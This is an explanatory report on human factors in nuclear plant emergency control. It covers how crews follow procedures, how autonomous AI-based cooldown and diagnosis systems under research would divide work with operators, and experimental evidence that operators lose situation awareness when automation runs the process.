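# Human factors of automated nuclear plant control and the design of operator intervention in autonomous emergency systems

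## How a nuclear plant is controlled in an emergency

Human factors engineering is the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines that people can work with well. In nuclear power, it applies mainly to the control room, where a small crew supervises a largely automated plant. In an accident, automatic systems shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling, and the crew directs the rest of the response by following emergency procedures. Engineers are now building systems, some based on artificial intelligence, that would also diagnose the accident and carry out the rest of the response. Operators would monitor such a system and step in if it went wrong. How well they could do so depends on what they can see of the system's work and how much time they have to act.

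### The plant and its automatic protection

About two-thirds of US plants are pressurized water reactors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safety Issues Pressurized Water Reactors* (2008). The core consists of 150 to 200 fuel assemblies inside a steel vessel. Large electric pumps drive water up through the core and around a closed loop, the primary circuit, at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, sets that pressure. The hot water flows through many narrow tubes in the steam generators and boils separate water outside the tubes, making the steam that turns the turbine. The tube walls keep the two bodies of water apart, so the steam side holds little or no radioactive material as long as no tube breaks. The primary circuit sits inside the containment, a concrete and steel building with walls three to five feet thick,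 according to *Pressurized Water Reactors*, a public guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The containment is designed to hold in the steam and radioactive material from a broken pipe.

Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of split atoms in it continue to decay. Right after shutdown, this decay heat is roughly 7% of the reactor's previous heat output, according to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*. It can fall to about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day, then declines much more slowly. Because a plant turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, one that supplies 1,000 megawatts to the grid has something like 200 megawatts of decay heat to remove at shutdown and about 30 a day later. That is enough to damage the fuel if the heat stays in the core. Most of an emergency response consists of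 keeping water on the core and carrying the heat from that water to the outside.

Automatic systems respond first. If the primary circuit leaks, pressure drops, and electric heaters in the pressurizer turn on to boil more water and restore the pressure. If the pressure keeps falling and reaches a preset value, the reactor protection system trips the reactor (operators also say "scrams") by dropping the control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction. The turbine trips as well. An emergency signal then starts safety injection, which sends cool water containing boron, another neutron absorber, into the primary circuit.

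The NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a training text, describes four injection systems for successively lower pressures. Three use pumps, each in duplicate, and can run on the plant's emergency diesel generators. The other is a set of tanks under nitrogen pressure, which empty into the circuit without electricity once the pressure there has dropped far enough. Auxiliary pumps feed water to the steam generators, and the steam produced there carries decay heat to the condenser or, if that is out of service, to the open air. If steam fills the containment, sprays start automatically and condense it.

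These automatic actions follow fixed logic. When a measured value crosses a limit, a pump starts or a valve moves. This logic does not identify what has failed, and the actions cannot continue indefinitely. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that after a pipe break, the injection pumps empty their storage tank in 30 to 45 minutes. They must then draw on the spilled water collected in a sump at the bottom of the containment. Meanwhile, operators have to work out what has broken, isolate it if possible, and lower the plant's temperature and pressure until ordinary shutdown cooling can take over.

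### What the crew does

In a typical US control room, a shift manager is in overall charge. A supervisor reads the procedure aloud and gives the orders, and two or more licensed reactor operators work the controls, usually one on the reactor side and one on the steam and turbine side. A shift technical advisor, who does not operate the controls, monitors plant safety independently. In modern digital control rooms, operators no longer have to walk along a wall of gauges. *Concept of an intelligent operator support system for initial emergency responses* (Kang and Lee, 2022) describes how each operator has a workstation and a large shared panel shows the plant's overall state and alarms.

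After a trip, the crew follows the emergency operating procedures, written or computerized steps that begin with checking the automatic systems and backing them up. *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (1984), a draft from one US plant, lists three purposes for the entry procedure: to verify that the automatic protection has responded properly, to assess the condition of the plant, and to direct the operator to the right recovery procedure. Procedures of this family have two columns. The left column gives an action and the response the operator should see, and the right column lists what to do if that response does not come. The first step is to verify the trip by checking that the lights showing the rods at the bottom of the core are lit, the trip breakers are open, and the neutron level is falling. If not, the operator trips the reactor by hand. If that also fails, the crew switches to a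 separate procedure for a reactor that will not shut down. The next steps check the turbine and the emergency power supply in the same way.

The crew then diagnoses the accident to choose a procedure. In Ginna Nuclear Power Plant's *Procedures Index* (2002), E-0 is the entry procedure, E-1 covers a loss of reactor or secondary coolant, E-2 the isolation of a faulted steam generator, and E-3 a ruptured steam generator tube. Event-based procedures like these work well when their writers foresaw the accident and the crew has recognized it. Kang and Lee write that plants had only event-based procedures before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and that it is hard to cope with unexpected events using these alone. Plants now combine them with symptom-based procedures, which start from the condition of the plant and can be used without knowing what has failed.

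The symptom-based part rests on the critical safety functions, the few conditions that must hold whatever the accident is. Kang and Lee use six for the Westinghouse-type plant in their simulator:

- subcriticality (the chain reaction stays stopped)
- core cooling
- heat sink (the heat has somewhere to go, normally the steam generators)
- integrity of the reactor coolant system
- integrity of the containment
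- reactor coolant inventory (there is enough water in the primary circuit)

On the APR1400, a South Korean reactor design, the crew first secures the safety functions that are in the worst state and then works through a diagnostic flowchart. If the symptoms match a known event, the crew starts the recovery procedure for that event, and the shift technical advisor checks the safety functions every 15 minutes. If a function fails its criteria, the crew returns to the flowchart and then follows a procedure to restore that function. If the symptoms match no known event, the crew goes straight to restoring functions in order of priority. The crew can therefore protect the core even if it has misdiagnosed the accident or cannot identify it.

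Each emergency procedure has to cover many possible scenarios, so operators check a lot of data that turns out to be irrelevant. They do this one step at a time while the plant keeps changing. Proposals to automate more of the response usually start from this burden.

### Which tasks a machine can take over, and how far

Everything the crew learns about the plant, and everything it does to the plant from the control room, goes through the human-system interface (HSI): the displays, alarms, procedures and controls through which operators see and act on the plant and its automation. The NRC's human factors guidance divides the work at this interface into five generic tasks. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, give an example of automation for each one:

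- **Monitoring and detection** means taking information from the plant to see whether it is operating correctly. An alarm system automates this.
- **Situation assessment** means judging whether conditions are acceptable and finding the cause if they are not. A computerized support system can do part of it, for instance by identifying the likely accident.
- **Response planning** means deciding on a course of action. A computer-based procedure can read plant data, work through the logic of a step and recommend what to do.
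- **Response implementation** means carrying out the plan. Automation can issue a sequence of control commands.
- **Interface management** means finding and arranging information on the screens. Automation can pick out the display that suits the current situation.

A machine can also do more or less of any one of these. O'Hara and colleagues chose a modified version of a scale by Charles Billings, who had studied automation in aircraft, to fit the automation already in nuclear plants. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), written for the NRC, sets out the scale's five levels, which divide the work as follows.

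| Level | The automation's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | None | Perform all functions and tasks |
| 2. Shared operation | Performs some functions or tasks | Perform the others |
| 3. Operation by consent | Acts when operators direct it to | Monitor closely, approve actions, and may intervene with commands that the automation follows |
| 4. Operation by exception | Runs essentially by itself unless defined circumstances arise | Approve critical decisions and may intervene |
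| 5. Autonomous operation | Runs entirely by itself; operators cannot normally disable it but may be able to start it by hand | Monitor, and perform backup if necessary, feasible and permitted |

The automatic reactor trip belongs at the fifth level of automation. A computer-based procedure that runs a fixed series of steps and then stops for the operator works by consent. If the operators choose to make each transition between steps themselves, the same procedure falls to the lower level of shared operation. For emergencies, the important boundary is between operation by consent, where the response stops if the crew does nothing, and operation by exception, where it continues except for critical decisions that still need approval.

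Existing designs automate some phases of a plant's operation more than others. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, the control system for normal operations such as start-up lets operators choose between manual control, guidance from the system, and automatic control. According to O'Hara and Higgins, this system never changes a safety system itself but prompts the operator to do so, and it reverts to manual operation when it detects a scram or a turbine trip. So the crew can choose to automate routine operation, but the first moments of an accident are always automatic, and people do most of what follows.

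The level of automation alone is a poor guide to how much of the job a machine does. An alarm system may monitor the plant without help and still leave all assessment, planning and action to the crew. The support system that Kang and Lee propose covers more of these stages. It checks the relevant plant values in parallel, traces the causes of abnormal ones, diagnoses the accident with a neural network and selects the procedure steps that apply. One such step is to stop the reactor coolant pumps if at least one safety injection pump is running and the pressurizer pressure is below 97 kilograms per square centimeter. The system would confirm that both conditions hold and display the task for an operator to carry out, whereas an autonomous emergency system would stop the pumps itself.

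Christopher Wickens and colleagues, whose work O'Hara and Higgins draw on, combine the level and stage of automation into one measure, the degree of automation. It rises when the automation does more of a given task, and also when it moves on to later stages, from gathering information toward acting on it. This definition puts systems in order but has no unit for measuring the differences between them. A system can be described by four levels, for monitoring, assessment, planning and implementation. An alarm system alone is (5, 1, 1, 1), Kang and Lee's adviser is roughly (5, 2, 2, 1), and a system that handles the accident by exception might be (5, 5, 4, 4). From each system to the next, some levels rise and none fall, so the degree of automation clearly increases. But a controller that only executes a sequence on command is (1, 1, 1, 3). The alarm system reaches a higher level and the controller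 works at a later stage, so ranking them requires first deciding how much a stage is worth. Experiments that compare "more" with "less" automation are easiest to interpret when they avoid such pairs.

### Why designers automate and why operators remain

Some tasks, such as the scram, are automated because people cannot do them reliably in the time available or to the precision required. Digital systems control the feedwater to the steam generators because operators found this difficult, though they could do it. Designers also hoped that automation would reduce workload and free the crew to think about the plant as a whole.

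Kang and Lee cite a risk analysis of a Korean plant in which human errors account for 44% of the calculated frequency of core damage. The figure measures the risk from human error in the plant as it is. Automation would not necessarily remove that risk, because a machine that took over the same actions would have failures of its own, including those caused by its designers' mistakes. O'Hara and Higgins describe a long-standing philosophy of automating everything that technology allowed, because operators were seen as the weak link. One result was that operators were left with the remaining tasks, whether or not people were good at them.

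In *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), an expert group convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency argued that operators would keep a role for the foreseeable future because nobody can make a plant perfect or fully predict how it and its staff will behave. As machines took over the tasks that follow fixed rules, the group expected the operator to become a "situation manager" who deals with the unexpected. The report's discussion of technology is dated, but its argument depends on whether designers have anticipated every situation, and better software does not settle that. Operators also know things that no sensor reports, such as that a piece of equipment is about to come back from maintenance.

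O'Hara and Higgins add two reasons. Some decisions have such serious consequences that human judgment should be part of them, and people are the last line of defense when automation fails. The last reason is the most awkward, because it assumes that a crew can take over, at short notice, work it no longer does. The IAEA group recognized this problem and advised designers to make systems reliable enough that operators need not step in when automation fails. It also advised them to make systems fail gradually, so that nobody has to take control suddenly in an area where they have had little practice.

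However, plants have a financial reason to reduce staff. Labor makes up well over half of a typical plant's operating and maintenance costs, according to a 2012 analysis by Thomas that O'Hara and Higgins quote. Thomas proposed replacing a large staff doing mostly manual work with a smaller staff running highly integrated technology. Designers of small modular reactors have taken this approach, and the NRC has identified the resulting staffing cuts as a potential safety issue.

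In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finalized Part 53, a new licensing framework for advanced reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). It creates a class of plants with "self-reliant" mitigation, meaning designs that meet the safety criteria without counting on human action to deal with the events in their safety analysis. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones at these plants, and Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes the effect as less need for site-specific operator licenses. In September the NRC proposed a wider overhaul that would also apply to existing plants. gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) lists more flexibility in licensing control-room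 staff among the changes.

The test for self-reliant mitigation covers accidents that the designers have analyzed. The IAEA group argued for keeping operators mainly because of accidents that the designers have not analyzed, so a plant can pass the test and still need someone in the control room who can take charge.

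## What an autonomous emergency system does and what it leaves to people

Since at least 2017, a group at Chosun University in South Korea has been developing a system to carry out most of the crew's work after a reactor trip. *Conceptual design of autonomous emergency operation system for nuclear power plants* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) sets out the overall design. The system covers the whole plant and uses artificial intelligence to perform the control functions needed in an emergency, with less operator intervention. It has several modules, and the prototype combines algorithms that the group had developed separately. Those algorithms and their successors show most clearly what such a system would do.

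This report uses "autonomous" as defined in *An autonomous control framework for advanced reactors* (Wood, Upadhyaya and Floyd, 2017), which distinguishes it from "automated". An automated controller runs a fixed algorithm and leaves most significant decisions to people, while an autonomous one also diagnoses faults, makes decisions and adapts to changing conditions. By this definition, the reactor trip is automated but not autonomous, even though it belongs at the top of the NRC's five levels of automation.

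### What the system has to control

Lee and Kim (2017), in *Autonomous Algorithm for Safety Function State of Nuclear Power Plant*, derived the controller's tasks from one goal, preventing core damage, under which they placed nine safety functions. These largely match the six critical safety functions described earlier but add hydrogen control and the supply of electric power and compressed air to other safety equipment. Each function depends on certain systems, and each system on certain components. For example, keeping enough water in the primary circuit requires the safety injection system, with its pump, tank and valve. The controller's inputs are the readings relevant to each component, and its outputs are the components' states.

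Lee and Kim classify the operation of present plants as shared. They aim for a system in which operators have no role or a minimal one, such as making critical decisions. Such a system could count as either autonomous operation or operation by exception on the NRC's scale.

Members of the group have described several parts of such a system. Yang worked on diagnosis in *Development of an Accident Diagnosis Algorithm based on LSTM* (2019). In *Development of Autonomous Operation Algorithm using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lee built a controller that cools the plant after a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), a leak or break in the primary circuit.

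| Part | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accident diagnosis (Yang) | Plant readings over time | Type of accident |
| Control of the safety systems (Lee and Kim) | 74 plant readings and 94 component states | 94 control signals |
| Cooldown by fixed rules (Lee) | Plant readings | On/off or open/close commands to the pressurizer heaters, charging and letdown valves, feedwater pumps and reactor coolant pumps |
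| Cooldown by learned control (Lee) | 5 plant readings and 12 component states | Positions of the pressurizer spray, auxiliary feedwater and steam dump valves; on/off commands to the safety injection pump and valve |

During the cooldown, Lee's system uses if-then rules where the procedures give a definite instruction, such as when to switch off the reactor coolant pumps. Operators rely on experience to decide how far to open a valve when the procedures give only a goal, such as a pressure to reach, and Lee used machine learning for those decisions.

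### Recognizing an accident from a series of readings

A single set of readings can fit several accidents. Low pressure in the primary circuit, for example, may come from a pipe break, a ruptured steam generator tube or a broken steam line. Crews tell them apart by comparing how pressures, temperatures and water levels change. A recurrent neural network similarly follows these changes by processing the readings one time step at a time and carrying an internal state forward. Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on more than about ten steps, because the corrections that training applies to earlier steps shrink toward zero or grow too large.

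The Chosun group therefore uses long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with a more stable memory. *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and PID Controllers* (2022) gives the equations. The central one updates the memory, c, at each time step t:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

Here g is new information computed from the latest readings and the network's previous output. The "forget gate" f and the "input gate" i are numbers between 0 and 1. The network keeps what it had stored when f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, and replaces it with g when the values are reversed. A third gate controls how much of the memory affects the output. The network computes all three gates using weights learned in training.

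The system can output a diagnosis, as in Yang's work, or a set of commands. Lee and Kim trained an LSTM to produce commands, using 206 simulated accidents that averaged about 30 minutes each. Automatic systems and a human operator had managed the plant together in these simulations. The network received ten seconds of readings at a time and learned to reproduce the control signals, so it imitated the combined actions of the operator and the automatic systems.

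Lee and Kim then tested it on a LOCA that was not in the training set. The network sprayed more water into the pressurizer and stopped a reactor coolant pump earlier than the operator and automatic systems had. It kept the water level in the core higher and cooled the plant faster. However, this was one simulated accident, and 120 of the 206 training accidents were also LOCAs. Lee and Kim claim better performance only for the kind of accident they trained the network on. Cooling too fast can also damage the reactor vessel.

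The network's outputs are numbers between 0 and 1, but a pump can only be on or off. Lee and Kim treat values up to 0.1 as off and values from 0.9 as on, and they give no rule for the values between. An operator would most need to know what the system is about to do when an output falls in that range.

### Learning to cool the plant within limits

In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") learns by trying actions on a simulator and receiving a numerical reward for the results. It does not need examples of operators' actions, so it can find strategies they did not use. The group's more recent emergency work uses a method called soft actor-critic, in which one neural network, the actor, chooses actions, and others, the critics, estimate how much reward will eventually follow from an action in a given situation. Training adjusts the critics to match the rewards the agent receives, and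 adjusts the actor toward actions the critics rate highly.

The word "soft" refers to a bonus for trying varied actions, which makes the agent less likely to settle early on a mediocre strategy. Seoung and Lee (2026), in *Automated Reward Shaping via Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Pressurizer Level Control*, write the quantity that training maximizes as

J = E[ Σ r(t) + α × H(t) ]

where E is the expected value, r(t) is the reward at step t, H(t) measures how varied the agent's choice of action is at that step, and α sets the size of the bonus.

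Lee's agent has to bring the coolant from about 260 °C and 80 kg/cm² after the trip to 170 °C and 29.5 kg/cm², where ordinary shutdown cooling can begin. It can cool the plant by no more than 55 °C per hour, so the 90-degree drop takes at least an hour and 38 minutes. It must also keep pressure and temperature within the limits of the pressure-temperature curve, because the coolant can boil if the pressure is too low for the temperature, and too high a pressure can overstress the vessel's steel as it cools. The pressurizer must stay between 20% and 76% full.

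Every second, the agent loses reward according to how far the coolant temperature is from a reference temperature, which starts at 260 °C and falls with time since the trip, and how far the pressure is from 29.5 kg/cm². The highest possible reward is zero. A training run fails if the plant leaves the pressure-temperature band and succeeds if the plant reaches the conditions for shutdown cooling. After more than 800 runs, Lee tested the agent on a simulated LOCA, and it brought the plant to those conditions within the limits.

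Finding out how often a trained agent would break a limit takes repeated runs. Seoung, Bae and Lee (2025), in *Evaluation of Noise Robustness of DRL-Based Autonomous Aggressive Cooldown Control*, measured this for a harder case, a small LOCA in which safety injection also fails. The crew then has to release steam from the steam generators to cool and depressurize the plant quickly, so that low-pressure injection can start. The cooling limit was 55.6 °C per hour. Seoung and colleagues trained agents with four reward formulas and ran each one ten times. In the table, d is the difference between the actual cooling rate and the limit.

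| Reward | How often cooling exceeded the limit | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 × (1 − d/5) if d is below 5, on either side of the limit | 61.5% | 9.5 |
| The same, but zero above the limit | 10.9% | 8.8 |
| 1000 × (1 − d/5)³ if d is below 5, but zero above the limit | 17.5% | 4.3 |
| 1000 if d is below 0.05, otherwise zero | 19.2% | 10.2 |

The first formula rewards the agent equally for being slightly under or slightly over the limit, and the agent was over more often than not. The third gave the most accurate control but led to more violations of the limit than the second. Most of the excursions were probably small, since these errors correspond to a typical deviation of 2 to 3 °C per hour. The target was also part of the problem, because all four agents aimed at the limit itself, with no margin. When Seoung and colleagues added noise to the signal for auxiliary feedwater flow,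 the errors grew by only about 1% to 2%, but the test covered only one of the many signals that can go wrong.

In the later paper *Adaptive Reward Shaping via Meta Reinforcement Learning for NPP Aggressive Cooldown Control*, Seoung and Lee (2026) let a second learning process choose the shape of the reward. The designer sets only the weights given to accurate tracking and to staying below the limit. With all the weight on staying below the limit, the agent never exceeded it, but its mean squared error was about 1,533, compared with about 80 for the other settings. This means it typically missed the target of 55.6 °C per hour by about 39 °C per hour, so it stayed below the limit by cooling the plant much too slowly.

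When the weights favored safety more moderately, the process produced two different strategies from the same settings. In one, the reward peaked at about 50 °C per hour, and in the other at about 60, which is above the limit. Seoung and Lee present this as a choice between control philosophies for operators to make. It also means that the specified priorities are not enough to predict how the controller will behave.

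### What has run on a real reactor by 2026

All these emergency results come from simulators. Most of the work used the Compact Nuclear Simulator, which Seoung and Lee describe as fast but low in fidelity. They plan to move to more detailed simulators. Lee points out that signals in a real plant contain noise that the simulator lacks, and that the plant may behave differently from the model.

Work on normal operation is also at the simulator stage. *Autonomous Normal Operation in SMRs* (Hong, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute automated power changes in a simulated small modular reactor, including raising power from zero to 100% and lowering it again. They broke each procedure into subtasks and automated those that operators had done by hand. At the start of each step, a window shows what the system is about to do, and the operator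 presses a button to execute it. Hong and colleagues call this "conditional autonomous operation", but on the NRC's scale it is operation by consent. They intend to reduce the operator's part in later versions. *Working to automate nuclear plant operations* (Apte, 2026) describes a supervisory control system that Lauren Fortier, a doctoral student at MIT and former naval reactor operator, developed on a simulator. Fortier is now working on remote operation of small plants that cannot afford a large staff.

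Engineers at Purdue University have tested automated control on a real reactor, a small research reactor called PUR-1. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reported in September 2026 that they had adjusted its power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. Adjusting the power of a small research reactor is a different problem from diagnosing an accident or removing decay heat from a large core.

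Some AI tools at US power plants search documents and control no equipment. In *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?*, Patel (2026) discusses their use for finding information in decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance.

### What changes for the person supervising it

Many automatic controllers in today's plants are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers. A PID controller adjusts one component, such as a valve, to keep a reading at a set point. It responds to the current gap between the reading and the set point, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. An operator who knows the reading and the set point can usually predict which way the valve will move.

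A learned controller is harder to predict because it can use several components together. The Chosun group compared learned controllers with PID controllers on a startup task, forming the steam bubble in the pressurizer. Three PID controllers opened the charging, letdown and spray valves at the same time to lower the pressure. The learned controllers coordinated the valves, at one point closing the letdown valve while keeping the charging valve shut. They moved the valves less often, which reduces wear, but an operator could not explain one valve's position without considering the others.

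A PID controller that the group had tuned by reinforcement learning was the most accurate in that comparison. Its average pressure error was 0.18 kg/cm², compared with 0.28 for the learned controllers and 0.32 for PID controllers tuned by a standard method. So for some tasks, designers can use machine learning to improve a controller while keeping a form that operators already understand.

With the layer sizes in the thesis, the actor network in Lee's emergency agent has more than 5,500 adjustable numbers, compared with three in a PID controller. Operators can check the fixed-rule part of the system against a procedure step. For the learned part, they can check whether the plant is moving toward the goal and staying within limits, but no step specifies that a valve should be 40% open. An operator working by hand would have no such step either, but could explain the choice to the supervisor.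 Getting an equivalent explanation from a neural network is a separate problem for the display's designers.

The controller may also face a situation its training did not cover. Seoung and colleagues note that most earlier studies tested an agent only in the environment where it had been trained. These studies did not systematically examine what happens when the target changes or when something the agent does not measure goes wrong. For instance, the learned part of Lee's controller receives no readings of radiation or containment pressure. If radioactive water were leaking through a steam generator tube, this part of the controller would have to act without the radiation alarm that would alert a crew. Its behavior might still look orderly, because it would keep producing valve positions from the readings it did have.

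A conventional protection system acts whenever a reading crosses a safety limit. In the learned cooldown controllers, the limit is part of the reward during training, which makes violations less likely but does not prevent them. Wood and colleagues propose a separate "limitation system" that overrides control actions that would take a reactor outside its analyzed conditions. A similar device could stop a learned controller from opening the steam valves further when cooling reached the limit. Operators could then rely on a simple fixed rule for that limit, but they would still have to judge whether the controller was pursuing the right strategy.

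### The work that remains

Park, Kim and colleagues, in *Analysis of Tasks in Autonomous Systems*, compared tasks in autonomous operation with those in existing plants. They used EMRALD, a risk assessment tool that models how events develop over time, to study human error and the timing of tasks. Even systems intended to run without people, they write, still need human actions, and these differ in kind from the actions in present plants. They found few studies of the errors people make in such work or of how to evaluate it. The designs described above would leave at least these tasks to the crew:

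- **Approving critical decisions**, if the system operates by exception. The crew needs to understand the accident well enough to refuse.
- **Checking the diagnosis.** A network trained on a fixed set of accidents may fit a new one into a familiar category. Designers can add a function that flags unfamiliar accidents, but the crew then has to work out what has happened.
- **Monitoring what the controller does not measure**, such as radiation or conditions in the containment, and using information that no sensor provides.
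- **Choosing between speed and safety margin.** In Seoung and Lee's method someone sets these priorities before training, and they do not change during an accident. If a leak gets worse and the plant needs a different balance, the crew has to notice.
- **Taking the next step when the controller's task ends.** Lee's agent brings the plant to the point where shutdown cooling can start. Operators, or another system, must then put that cooling into service.
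- **Taking over after a failure**, whether in the controller, its sensors or the equipment it commands.

Most of these tasks involve judgment, and several arise only after something has gone wrong. During a cooldown of more than an hour and a half, the crew might have little to do until a task suddenly became urgent. To do it well, they would need to know what had happened in the plant until then.

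## How operators lose track of the plant when automation controls it

An operator who cools a plant by hand learns about its condition from the work. Before opening a steam dump valve further, the operator judges how fast the temperature is falling and predicts how the change will affect it, then opens the valve and checks the prediction. If the temperature falls less than expected, the operator has a reason to suspect a fault before any alarm sounds. When a controller moves the valve instead, nobody in the control room has to make the prediction, so the same discrepancy can go unnoticed.

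Human factors researchers describe operators as "out of the loop" when they no longer control the process and are therefore worse at noticing, understanding and correcting its faults. Once automation takes control, operators look at the plant less often because they rarely see anything that calls for action. The readings no longer show them the effects of their own commands, and a controller that compensates for a fault may hold the readings steady. As operators check fewer readings and make fewer predictions, they stop updating their mental picture of the process. If something then fails, they notice late and need more time to work out what state the plant is in.

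Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, distinguish the delay in noticing a problem from the delay in understanding it, and warn that the second may be long enough to prevent an effective response. They cite a review by Charles Billings that traced six major aircraft accidents directly to failures to monitor an automated system. A review of accidents shows that such failures can happen, but it leaves out the flights on which the crew caught the fault in time.

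### The tasks that automation leaves over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from aircraft. When designers automate as much as they can, operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, which the designers may have given little thought to supporting. Operators usually also have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

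Citing vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source of information effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Automatic alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

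Plants use automatic control because it does the job better than an operator, often by weighing more variables and deciding faster. Even an attentive operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If designers automated those decisions because human judgment was not good enough, the operator's approval is weak evidence that they are correct. The problem is worse with the learned cooldown controllers described earlier, which have no written rules to check.

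The half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, so it is less relevant in the first minutes after a reactor trip, when operators have plenty to look at. It becomes more relevant once an autonomous system has stabilized the plant and is cooling it smoothly for another hour.

Operators who control a process remember its readings, along with the results of predictions and decisions they have already made, which they will use in their next actions. An operator might know, for instance, that a tank will run low in ten minutes, or that a pump has already failed to start twice. Bainbridge called this knowledge "working storage". It takes time to build, so operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from automation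 lacks that time and must act on minimal information.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, and Bainbridge did not test it as a whole. She also conceded that manual operators may be just as poor at noticing changes in variables outside their control task. If so, automation would do the most harm to operators' knowledge of the variables they used to control.

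### Three ways to lose awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley described three ways automation reduces operators' situation awareness, which O'Hara and Higgins summarize as changes in vigilance and complacency, a shift from an active to a passive role, and changes in the quality of feedback.

Vigilance suffers partly because monitoring is hard work. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, note that an operator who monitors automation has less to control but often too many parts of the process to watch. Studies cited by Willems and Heiney found that sustained monitoring causes considerable fatigue and that people rate its workload as high. Complacency, a form of misplaced trust, also gives operators a reason to look less often.

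Feedback can get worse when a designer deliberately removes display details that the operator no longer needs in order to act, or accidentally fails to replace a cue that came with manual control. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that was gradually losing power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would have had to apply the extra rudder, and would probably have wondered why it was needed.

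The passive role is harder to separate from the other two, since someone who only watches may also pay less attention. Endsley and Kiris tried to separate it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations or decisions from stored rules. They varied how much control people kept, then made the system fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more control had higher situation awareness and were better able to do the task by hand. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the lower awareness under automation. If they were right, better alarms and fuller displays would solve only part of the problem, because an operator can have all the information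 and still not process it actively.

In an air traffic study by Willems and Heiney, sixteen certified controllers worked both as the radar controller, who directs the aircraft, and as the data controller, who assists. They had better situation awareness when they directed the traffic. This difference may come from where they looked as well as from their role, because with more automation, data controllers shifted their attention from the radar display to the new planning tool.

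Kaber and Endsley had thirty university students eliminate colored boxes that moved toward the center of a screen, using ten divisions of the work between person and computer. In some trials, the automation failed three times and left the student in manual control for a minute. In others, the screen froze so that the students could answer questions about the situation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a fuller account by the same researchers, covers what happened after the failures. According to Willems and Heiney's summary, students recovered more slowly when the automation had let them line up targets in advance, presumably because they were thinking about later targets. Yet situation awareness was better at some of the higher levels of automation. Good awareness scores during normal operation therefore do not guarantee a quick recovery,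 and a person can be busy with the task and still lose track of what is happening now.

### The Idaho experiments

Idaho National Laboratory tested these ideas in two experiments for the US Department of Energy's advanced reactor program. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, describe both. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant that mixed an invented chemical with hot water for two customers. They had to keep seven values within range: four tank levels, one temperature and two concentrations. There were four conditions:

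- **Manual:** participants controlled every pump, valve and heater.
- **Intermediate:** the computer suggested corrections and carried them out if the participant confirmed.
- **Adaptable:** participants chose which of four parts of the process to hand over to the computer.
- **Automatic:** the computer ran everything, and participants watched and took over if it failed.

The first experiment tested 101 psychology students for about an hour each. It found no difference in situation awareness between the conditions, but many students lost control of the process and never regained it, so the result provides little evidence about automation.

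For the second experiment, the researchers simplified the controls and recruited 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators. Participants first had to run the process manually for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. They then worked for 20 minutes in each of the four conditions on each of four days. Each run included two changes in what a customer wanted and two faults, such as a pump that gradually lost flow without an explicit warning. The researchers measured how long any value was out of range in the minute after each event. They also froze the simulation three times per run to ask which values were out of range and what had happened in the previous three minutes.

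| Average result | Manual | Intermediate | Adaptable | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds out of range in the minute after production resumed with a customer's new settings | 8.0 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Seconds out of range in the minute after a fault | 5.8 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 16.7 |
| Safety shutdowns per fault | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Score for the current state (out of 7) | 6.83 | about 6.94 | about 6.94 | about 6.94 |
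| Score for recent events (out of 6) | 5.81 | 5.74 | 5.74 | 5.73 |

Automation helped during normal operation but hurt after a fault, when the process spent almost three times as long out of range in the automatic condition as in the manual one. Part of this gap came from an extra step rather than from lost awareness. Participants in manual control only had to adjust the failing pump, whereas those in the automatic condition first had to right-click it and choose manual from a menu. That step probably took a few seconds at most, so most of the 11-second difference remains unexplained.

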